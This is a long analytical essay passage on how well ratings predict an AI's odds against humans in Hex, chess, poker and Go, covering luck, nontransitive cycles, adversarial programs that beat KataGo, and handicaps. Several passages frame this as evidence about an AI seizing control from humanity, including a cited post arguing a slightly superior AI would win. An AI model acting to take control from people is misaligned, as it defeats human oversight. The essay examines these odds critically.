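An AI stops getting stronger once it plays perfectly, and reaching that limit takes more computing power on bigger boards. Jones trained a perfect Hex player for the nine-by-nine board in just under three hours on a single graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven, so an 11-by-11 board would need about 49 times as much as a nine-by-nine one. He also found that computing power during play could substitute for training. A network with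 ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. He did not know whether strength would rise as smoothly in other games, since Hex has unusually simple rules. To get odds from a claim that one AI has a hundred times another's computing power, a forecaster would need to know how much strength extra computing power adds in that game, and that neither AI has reached the point where it stops helping.

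There is no perfect chess player to measure against, but draw rates give some idea of how close engines are to perfect play. In Berg's data, from around 2020, draws between equally rated engines rose from 46% to 84% of games as the ratings increased. If an engine drew 84% of its games against the best possible opponent and lost the rest, that opponent would score 58%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 56 points.

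By the same reasoning, an engine's odds against the best humans have a limit. If Carlsen could draw one game in 50 against perfect play, no engine would ever score more than 99% against him. Amateurs can't count on such draws, because a player rated 1100 makes losing mistakes in practically every game. Engines already beat them almost every time, so a stronger engine would barely change the result.

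*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models the link between general ability and strength at a particular game in much the same way. In its model, strength rises with general ability only between a floor, below which a player can't play the game competently, and a skill ceiling.

### Luck in one game and over many

Chance limits a stronger player's odds of winning a single game, even when there is plenty of room for better play. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) used ratings to measure how much chance a game contains. If results were pure luck, all players would have about the same rating, and the more skill matters, the further their ratings spread out. The researchers applied this to large sets of results from chess, poker, backgammon and other games, and estimated that poker contains about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three out of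 four games.

Deciding some games by chance reduces the stronger player's odds of winning each game. A chess player with an 800-point advantage has an expected score of 0.99. If a coin flip decides three quarters of the games, that score falls to 0.6225, and odds of 100 to 1 become 1.6 to 1. Even a player who wins every game not decided by a coin flip has an expected score of only 0.625. But over 100 games with the same share of coin flips, the player with the 800-point advantage has about a 99% chance of winning more than half.

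A typical good poker player has a much smaller advantage than that. In Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, Lambrecht said that after about 100 games, a player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games. If he meant a 75% chance, the better player wins about 53.4% of single games.

A weakness of the method is that the spread of ratings also depends on who plays. Lambrecht found a narrower spread in faster poker formats and at higher stakes. Faster formats may well leave more to luck. But higher stakes don't change the rules, so the spread there is more likely narrower because weak players avoid expensive tables. A game can therefore look like a matter of luck because its players are about equally good, and a forecaster would learn little from those ratings about how a much stronger AI would do.

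Playing many hands of poker reduces the effect of luck on the result, so the stronger player is more likely to finish ahead. In January 2017, Libratus, an AI program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four human professionals and finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, was $100, so Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

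The result of a single hand varies far more than that. If we assume a standard deviation of 15 big blinds per hand, then after *n* hands the expected lead is 0.147 × *n* big blinds, with a standard deviation of 15 × √*n*. The lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, but the luck grows only with its square root:

| Hands | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
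|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 150 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 474 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1,470 | 1,500 | 84% |
| 120,000 | 17,640 | 5,196 | 99.97% |

A player with the same advantage is therefore barely a favorite over 100 hands but almost certain to win over 120,000. An AI's chance of winning at poker depends on the length of the match as well as on how much stronger it is.

The last row calls for some of the same caution as titotal's odds, because it depends on the assumptions that the average from one match is the program's true advantage and that this advantage stays the same from hand to hand. Playing more hands averages out the luck of the cards, but it doesn't correct a mistake about which player is better. A long match also gives the humans time to find an exploit, and a fault in the program would affect thousands of hands at once.

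### Multiplying odds across rating steps

A 2026 forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, uses long odds to argue that an AI would only have to be slightly but consistently better than people at most things to take control from them. The writer describes a game modeled on Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, with ratings from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player at 2,000 to 2,500. The writer supposes that a player who gains 1,500 points can raise their team's chance of winning from 50% to about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. There are eight such steps from 2,000 to 14,000, and multiplying the odds for all eight gives 6,561 to 1.

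The result is very sensitive to the 75%, which is only a rough figure in the post. With 70% per step, the final odds are 879 to 1, and with 80% they are 65,536 to 1. An error of five percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed in results between neighboring players, changes the final odds by a factor of seven to ten.

The multiplication also assumes that each step triples the odds, however many steps came before it. The eighth step has to help as much against an average team as against a team only one step behind. That may be false in a game with ten players, because there is a limit to how much one player can do.

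Luck would break the assumption as well. Suppose that a lost connection or some other accident decides 10% of games and favors each side equally often. A player who wins 75% of all games against an opponent one step below then wins 78% of the games decided by skill, which is odds of 3.5 to 1. Over eight steps, skill alone gives odds of more than 22,000 to 1. But the player still loses half of the games decided by accident, which is 5% of the total, so the real odds are 19 to 1. Games between opponents one step apart would not reveal this limit, because the stronger side would win 75% of them at every step.

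The writer thinks 6,561 to 1 is probably too low, because better players cope better with randomness and have fewer weaknesses to exploit. This is plausible for the kind of luck that players can prepare for. The writer also claims that above some rating, an average team would never win "barring force majeure act of god." That exception is the difficulty with all such odds, because events of that kind may happen more often than once in 6,561 games.

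Multiplying odds can give the wrong result even in a game without accidents or cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Suppose Ann beats both Ben and Cleo 55% of the time, perhaps because her cautious style keeps every game close, while Ben beats Cleo 95% of the time. The game is transitive, with Ann the best player and Cleo the worst. Multiplying Ann's odds against Ben (1.2 to 1) by Ben's against Cleo (19 to 1) makes Ann a 23 to 1 favorite against Cleo, but her real odds are 1.2 to 1. If all three play each other equally often, the Elo system rates Ben above Ann because he collects more points.

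Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, called consistency, in addition to strength. They predict results by multiplying the gap in strength by both players' consistency, so the same gap makes an upset less likely between consistent players than between erratic ones. This would fit Berg's finding that underdogs do better than predicted in games between humans and worse in games between engines. Games between a human and an engine would fall somewhere in between, but estimating where would require data from such games, which are rarely played.

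## When strength depends on the opponent

A forecaster could put Ann, Ben and Cleo in order because their results were transitive. Some groups of players have no such order. Suppose one person always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so each scores 50% overall and the Elo system gives all three the same rating. Its expected score for every game is then 0.5, although every result is certain in advance.

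No other set of ratings would do better. Paper's rating would have to be higher than rock's, scissors' higher than paper's, and rock's higher than scissors', which is impossible.

### A cycle among Go programs

Cycles also occur in serious games such as Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a policy network, which suggests promising moves, with a value network, which estimates who is winning. Its developers also tested versions that used only one of these networks. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) looked at how two of these versions did against each other and against Zen, a commercial Go program.

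| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. They are fitted to match each player's total score, and many different sets of results add up to the same totals. In these three pairings, the policy version scored 65% on average, the value version 55% and Zen 30%. The policy version has the highest rating because it always beats Zen, so Elo also favors it against the value version, even though it usually loses those games.

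Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for any three players A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. Here the odds are 7 to 3 that the value version beats the policy version, and 3 to 2 that Zen beats the value version. If the odds that the policy version beats Zen are 99 to 1, the product is about 350.

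Their extended rating gives each player two more numbers, *a* and *b*, which describe style. To predict a game, it adds a correction to the rating gap:

rating gap + (a₁ × b₂ − b₁ × a₂)

The first player's style numbers are a₁ and b₁, and the opponent's are a₂ and b₂. Swapping the players reverses the sign, so one player's gain from the style matchup is the other's loss. If three equally rated players have styles spaced evenly around a circle, each gets a bonus against the next player and an equal penalty against the one before, as in rock-paper-scissors.

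The extended rating gives the right favorite in all three pairings, but Balduzzi and colleagues had a lot of freedom to fit the data, because they used 24 numbers (three for each of eight programs) to describe only 28 pairings. The style numbers have to be estimated from past games against varied opponents, and nobody has such games for a new AI that has never played a human.

The mix of opponents affects ordinary ratings as well. Entering ten copies of Zen in the tournament would raise the policy version's rating without making it any better at Go.

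### Cycles as a spinning top

The three programs in this cycle were close in strength. The largest gap between their Elo ratings, which gave the 67% prediction, was only about 123 points. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed a reason to expect cycles mainly among players of similar strength. They pictured all the strategies for a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents general strength, and the width at any height represents how much strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

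The spinning top is narrow at its upper end because few strategies come close to perfect play. It is also narrow at the bottom because losing to every opponent takes some skill too. The wide middle contains a huge number of mediocre strategies, each good against some opponents and bad against others.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist. Two Go players could each begin by signaling an identity number through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. They would then consult a shared list that assigns a winner to each pairing, and the designated loser would resign. Whoever writes the list can create any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all the strategies. The order in which a player fills 180 points can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of results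 among 47 strategies. No human would play like this, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies.

Experiments on nine games support this. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths, including some designed to lose, and had them all play one another. They looked for a mix of programs that no single program could beat on average, set those programs aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. Without cycles, every layer would contain one program. In all nine games, the layers were largest at middling strength and smaller among the strongest and weakest programs.

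A thousand programs is a tiny sample, because tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. The Go programs also played on a three-by-three board. The pattern fails in some games. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the layers kept growing towards the top, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which battlefields get the most troops. Blotto is a simple model of a military contest, although Czarnecki and colleagues regard it as a game for theorists. The spinning top may therefore not describe conflicts outside the games people play for fun.

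If the picture is right, cycles should hardly matter at very large rating gaps. A player's style might help against opponents of similar strength, but all of those players would lose to someone far above their level. A forecaster could then ignore style when predicting a match between Stockfish and Carlsen. However, experiments with a superhuman Go program have since produced a cycle that spans a far larger gap than this picture allows.

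### A poor player that beats KataGo

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, is far stronger than any human at Go. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and had the adversary play against it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so the training started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

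A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and produced a second adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often doesn't drop until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

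More search reduced KataGo's loss rate, but it still lost most games. Wang and colleagues measured search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

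By the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 points. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs, even though amateurs lose to professionals and professionals lose to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. A defender of the spinning top could answer that KataGo is still far from the tip. A perfect player could not be part of such a cycle, because perfect play has no weakness to exploit. If so, a program can be far better than every human and still not be near the tip. Also, the search programs in Czarnecki and colleagues' sample tried to win or lose against any opponent. Opponents built to beat one particular program are so rare among all possible strategies that this kind of sample would almost certainly miss them.

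People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Others have used the ring attack against at least four more Go programs.

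### Attempts to repair the weakness

A human beginner can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation, but KataGo remained vulnerable to a further-trained adversary even after practicing against the attack. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it again won almost half of its games, even with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

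Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two more-ambitious repairs. In one, they trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat KataGo, which then learned to beat that adversary. In the other, they trained a new Go program using a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. KataGo's networks were convolutional, meaning they processed the board by combining information from small patches, and Wu had suggested that this might be why they misjudged large rings.

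| Program | Repair | Visits per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy of KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
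| New Go program | transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on both the protective training and the adversary's skill. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments by the research organization FAR.AI, gives an adversary win rate of 27% against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 version had more protective training but lost 56% of its games at that setting, because Tseng and colleagues had trained a better adversary by then.

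All the attacks in the table are variations on the ring. Humans find them similar and about equally easy to avoid, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The adversary that used this trick won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

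The repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early starting point against the nine-round program. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help.

The transformer result shows that convolution was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself may never encounter a ring that is built or attacked properly, so its errors in judging when a ring is safe go uncorrected. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but KataGo's training evidently stopped well short of that. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly at play without exploitable weaknesses, as some successful poker programs do.

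Volunteers have kept training KataGo since then, and the project announced a new and very strong network in April 2026. The project bases its ratings only on games between KataGo networks, and uses a variety of them "to avoid rock-paper-scissors." This helps with cycles among those networks, but the pool contains no adversary trained to beat them. In mid-2026 the project also released transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Tseng and colleagues' transformer could still be beaten with the ring, so the new design alone gives little reason to think the weakness is gone. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the 2026 networks.

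At least one top player thinks people can still win this way. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, describes a livestream by Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017. He said that a human can now beat the strongest programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even when giving them nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick.

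These were remarks on a livestream, not match results, and nobody outside DeepMind can test the claim about AlphaGo. The claim isn't far-fetched, though, since Wang and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which an adversary won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, at 800 visits.

### Average and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is its expected score against a pool of ordinary opponents, which Elo ratings measure. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against the opponent best suited to beating it. The Go program KataGo is superhuman in average strength, but against an opponent who has studied it and knows the ring attack, it can be weaker than a human beginner.

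An AI with a high rating can still lose to some opponents most of the time. Suppose an AI scores 99% against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in a thousand knows an exploit that wins 90% of the time. The AI's overall score is then 98.9%, which lowers its rating by only about 15 points. That rating implies odds of about 90 to 1 in the AI's favor, but the odds are 9 to 1 against it when the opponent knows the exploit.

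Ordinary games can't establish a system's worst-case strength, because at best they show that nobody has found an exploit yet. Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues' work, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Training an adversary is a better test because the adversary is trained to find a way to beat that particular opponent. A failed attack still shows only that the effort put into it was not enough. In the nine-round experiment, three of the adversaries did badly against the versions they were trying to beat, but the final adversary beat those same versions even when they searched deeply.

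Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their results don't establish that Stockfish has a comparable weakness. But they show that a program can have such a weakness despite a large lead in average strength. Forecasts from ratings are therefore most reliable when the weaker side plays in the ordinary way and has had little chance to study the stronger side.

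### What people need in order to find an exploit

Wang and colleagues had advantages that they might not have against a real opponent. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could run its network on any position. KataGo's whole training history was public, so they could practice against weaker versions first. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

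An exploit is much easier to use than to find. Pelrine needed the adversary's game records and a good knowledge of Go, and most people who have copied the attack didn't need to train anything. An exploit found on one program can also work on another. Without any extra training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did better with the same idea, beating Leela Zero even at 100,000 visits. This is presumably because a person who understands why a trick works can adjust it to a new opponent.

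Low win rates like these are more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At a win rate of 3.5%, an attacker has a 3.5% chance in a single contest, but if the games are independent, the chance of at least one win rises to 51% in 20 games and 97% in 100.

Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, even before anyone had tried to fix the weakness. An AI that kept training would therefore be harder to attack than one that had stopped, because people would be practicing against a version that had since been replaced.

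The computing requirements also favor a system that can respond. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single attack that doesn't change takes little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. After each round of defense, the program beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search. After most rounds of attack, the new adversary could beat the program again, at least when the program searched little. The result of a game therefore depended largely on which side had trained last. The researchers suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still searching for an exploit, but they did not test any.

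For such a defense to work, the AI has to detect that something is wrong and learn the right lesson from it. KataGo's repairs began only after people had published the attack and Wu had added the positions to its training. Even then, it learned to avoid particular rings without learning the general problem with them. A human who loses this way will usually watch for rings of any shape in the next game. An AI that learned as quickly would probably lose only once to each exploit, which would be enough for people only if a single win decided the contest.

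## What advantages can offset a gap in strength

A weaker player who hasn't found an exploit can still win by starting the game ahead. Chess and Go players have used head starts for centuries to make uneven games worth playing. A compensating advantage is anything apart from better play that raises one side's chance of winning, such as an extra piece, more thinking time or help from a stronger player.

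The simplest way to measure such an advantage is to find two players whom it makes equal. The break-even rating is the rating a human needs to score 50% against a given AI at a given handicap and time control. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines, estimated that the break-even rating against the engine Leela when it starts without a rook is about 2400 if the human has 90 minutes and about 2500 if the human has 45.

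The value of a handicap in rating points is the AI's rating minus the break-even rating. A player who is 800 points stronger and gives a handicap worth 600 points should score 0.76, as if the gap were 200 points. Differences in strength can also be converted into material. Nineteenth-century chess players had no ratings, so they called an amateur a "rook player" if he needed a rook's head start against a master. Both conversions are complicated by the fact that the same handicap is worth more to some players than to others.

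### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose chance in an ordinary game against Stockfish was nominally 1 in 1.3 million, tried in 2023 to find the handicap that would make the games close. They wanted to know how far extra resources can make up for lesser intelligence, with a conflict between AI and humanity in mind. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish 14's side in Lichess's board editor and played it at the site's highest level, where it took one second per move. Their own rating of about 1100 came from an online calculator, which converted Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid.

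When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering their own queen. With Stockfish missing two bishops, they won two games and lost two. With it missing a rook, they lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get their first win. They played a few games with it missing a knight and lost them all badly.

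| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material at the start, titotal to Stockfish | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating | Value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% | 3931 | 2,831 points |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% | 3549 | 2,449 points |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% | 2873 | 1,773 points |

The equivalent ratings in the table are performance ratings against Stockfish, which titotal took to be rated 3549. A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(9) = 382 points. In ordinary games, a player would need a rating of 3931 (3549 + 382), which titotal rounded to 3900, to do as well as titotal did with an extra queen. titotal gave 2750 for rook odds, but that corresponds to a win rate of 1%. A win rate of 2% gives 2873, and counting the draw as half a point raises the score to 3% and the rating to about 2945.

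These ratings apply only to games against Stockfish 14, and they rest on very few games. Nine wins out of ten is consistent with a true win rate for titotal anywhere from 56% to 99.7%, or an equivalent rating from about 3590 to more than 4500. But the gap between the rook and the other two handicaps is too large to be due to luck.

### Trading pieces when ahead

titotal's strategy at queen odds was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set apart from the king is worth 39. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30, and titotal has 30% more. If both sides trade off all their knights and bishops, titotal has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, which is 50% more. If the rooks go too, the count is 17 to 8. The lead is nine points throughout, but it grows in proportion to what remains.

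Trading pieces also leaves the stronger player with fewer ways to use its skill, because trapping a piece requires other pieces. In games against Stockfish, titotal sometimes lost several pawns or a whole piece to its tricks and still won, because by then Stockfish had too little material left to exploit its gains.

A rook is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal's win rate fell from 50% at two-bishop odds to 2% at rook odds. According to titotal, the extra rook starts in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game, when the board has emptied. Until then, the amateur is effectively playing Stockfish with equal forces, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the material by the time the rook could join in. In one such game, titotal was still three points ahead and saw that a knight was about to attack their king and rook at the same time.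 They moved the rook away and promptly lost it to a bishop that attacked the same two pieces.

Kaufman likewise thinks the usual values apply to endgames and are misleading at the start of the game. If removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, he puts a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Two bishops are then worth 7, three points more than a rook, which fits titotal's results much better.

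In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had 420 versions of the chess engine Stockfish 11 play each other. Each version combined one of 20 search depths with either a full set of pieces or one of 20 sets with pieces missing. Starting without a bishop and a pawn weakened Stockfish more than starting without a rook, although standard piece values rate the rook one point higher than the bishop and pawn together.

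### The value of a knight at different levels

A handicap is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. In a 2008 comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated how far apart two players must be for a knight to make them equal:

| Stronger player's rating | Break-even rating at knight odds | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| about 3400 | about 2400 | about 1,000 points |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
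| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |

The second row comes from Kaufman's many games with his own students, while the others are rougher guesses. He thought a knight might be worth only 50 points for average eight-year-olds, because weak players often give away a piece or more, so an extra knight at the start may not last.

A toy model produces a similar pattern. Suppose two equal players keep losing material to each other by mistake, and whoever has more at the end wins. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of one point, a player with a three-point head start wins 99.9% of games, and the head start is worth about 1,150 rating points. With a standard deviation of three points, the player wins 84% of games and the head start is worth 290. With ten points, as might be the case for children, the player wins 62% and the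 head start is worth about 80.

titotal's father, a strong tournament player, often beat titotal at queen odds when titotal was a child. The adult titotal beat Stockfish, which is far stronger than the father, at the same handicap. The child would blunder pieces and let the lead slip, while the adult knew to trade them off.

Hintze's results from engine games partly contradict Kaufman's view. The value of a missing piece depended on strength, but the weakest and strongest versions of Stockfish both lost more rating points than the mid-strength ones. Versions that searched only a few moves ahead also lost more than those that searched deeply. Hintze suspected that this was partly because the versions that searched deeply drew more games, and partly a side effect of the rating scale. The raw ratings ran from about −2500 to 5000, and he had to convert them to a realistic range.

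A weak engine also makes different mistakes from a weak human. Even a version of Stockfish that looks only one move ahead checks simple captures, so it probably leaves pieces unprotected much less often than a beginner does. Those mistakes cause Kaufman's pattern, so his estimates are likely the better guide to games between people.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player gets a head start by placing extra stones on the board. The player with more points wins, so the head start can be measured in the same units as the result. In Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo, his two extra stones were worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), while 信報財經新聞 put his lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore recovered 12 to 14 points of the head start in the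 second game and about 7 in the third.

Shin's plan in the second game resembled titotal's trades. Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he tried to keep his lead. 羊城晚报 remarked that strong players facing an AI generally have to avoid fights to keep a head start, because an AI that starts a fight has almost always calculated what follows.

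Shin also had five hours to play his moves, while KataGo had to make each of its moves within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the stones and the extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. The result can't show how much each advantage contributed.

Results from faster games suggest that the time mattered. Professionals regularly play casual games against Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, with a two-stone head start and a minute a move. Fine Art wins about 90% of these games, according to Lantz's *go lives*, so even with two stones the professionals are about 380 rating points short of breaking even. Its win rate was already similar in January 2018, when it won 30 of 34 such games, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*.

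Before the match, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that the program was about two stones stronger than the best professionals at tournament speed. He thought a gap of three or four stones was plausible against weaker professionals or in very fast games. Shin's result fits that estimate, though three games are too few to confirm it.

### Extra time and borrowed moves

The value of thinking time in chess is easier to measure, because Lichess lets players in its tournaments give up half their time before a game. *Fair time handicaps*, an article on the site, uses tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did this. Halving the clock lowered that player's performance by 155 rating points in five-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 293 in one-minute games. A player rated 1800 who gives up half of five minutes therefore plays like someone rated 1645. The true loss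 may be larger for most people, since players who are good at moving quickly are probably the most likely to accept the handicap.

The article also reports a small tournament among five friends, with clocks set using these figures. The strongest player, rated 2217, had about one minute when playing White against the weakest, rated 1969, who had four. Both gained two seconds per move. The favorites scored 10.5 points in 20 games, close to half, and the lowest-rated player won the tournament.

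Extra thinking time also helps humans a lot against engines. The Leela Chess Zero project compared games at rook odds in which the humans had three minutes plus two seconds per move with games in which they had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, but its performance rating was about 590 points lower when the humans had more time. Over 40 moves, the longer time control gives the humans about 25 times as long, which works out to about 125 rating points for each doubling of their time. This figure is rough because the blitz opponents were elite grandmasters and the others were mostly much weaker.

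A weaker player can also get help from a stronger one. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) simulated games between two equally strong engines in which a much stronger engine supplied White with up to four moves.

| Moves supplied | White's average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | – |
| 1 | 0.67 | 116 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 203 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 294 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 395 |

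The last column converts Keren's scores to rating points with the Elo formula and subtracts White's small advantage from moving first. Each extra move raises the score by less than the one before, mainly because a score can't go above 1. In rating points, the fourth move helps about as much as the second. Four borrowed moves are worth about as much as Kaufman's knight is to a player rated 1400 facing one rated 1800. People would probably gain less than the engines did, because they more often fail to win from good positions.

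### Stockfish is bad at giving odds

titotal's results are hard to reconcile with Kaufman's estimates. If a knight is worth only 200 or 300 points to someone rated around 1100, two bishops should not be worth 2,449. In 2024, Kaufman also estimated the handicaps that would let various players break even with Magnus Carlsen in rapid chess. A player rated 1200 would need Carlsen to start without his queen and a knight, and one rated 1000 would need him to give up both knights as well as the queen. titotal's rating lies between those two, yet they broke even with Stockfish, which is much stronger than Carlsen, when it was missing only two bishops.

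The likely explanation, and the main objection to the experiment, is that Stockfish was not built or trained to play from behind. It chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it has little basis for preferring a trap that an amateur would almost certainly fall into. It may instead pick a move that only delays defeat, or accept the trades that titotal wanted. Its developers tune it for games that start with equal material, and that process doesn't reward tricking a weak opponent.

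A strong human in the same position would keep pieces on the board, complicate the game and set traps. titotal suggested that a grandmaster might therefore do better than an engine here. Hikaru Nakamura reached a rating of about 2500 on Chess.com in a series of fast online games in which he deliberately gave up his queen early. Doing this is easier than starting without a queen, and the short time controls helped him, but by the end his opponents were far stronger than titotal.

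One reader of the experiment had given titotal a 1% chance at queen odds and felt cheated on learning that titotal had changed strategy to suit the handicap. Stockfish played as it always does, so the experiment measured how well one program gives odds. That is weak evidence of how well a player of the highest possible skill could give them. Against an opponent better at playing from behind, titotal would have needed a larger head start. Kaufman reports that a human now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz with a version of Leela that starts without its queen.

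## How an AI can win from a losing position against people

Stockfish plays badly from behind partly because its developers never needed it to do otherwise. Around the end of 2023, volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero project began building programs to play well from losing positions. Anyone can challenge them on Lichess, and the project had counted more than a million games by December 6, 2025, about 700,000 of them with Leela playing without its queen. The programs choose moves based on how a person is likely to reply, and they have beaten grandmasters from positions that ordinary engines evaluate as lost.

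### Perfect and fallible opponents

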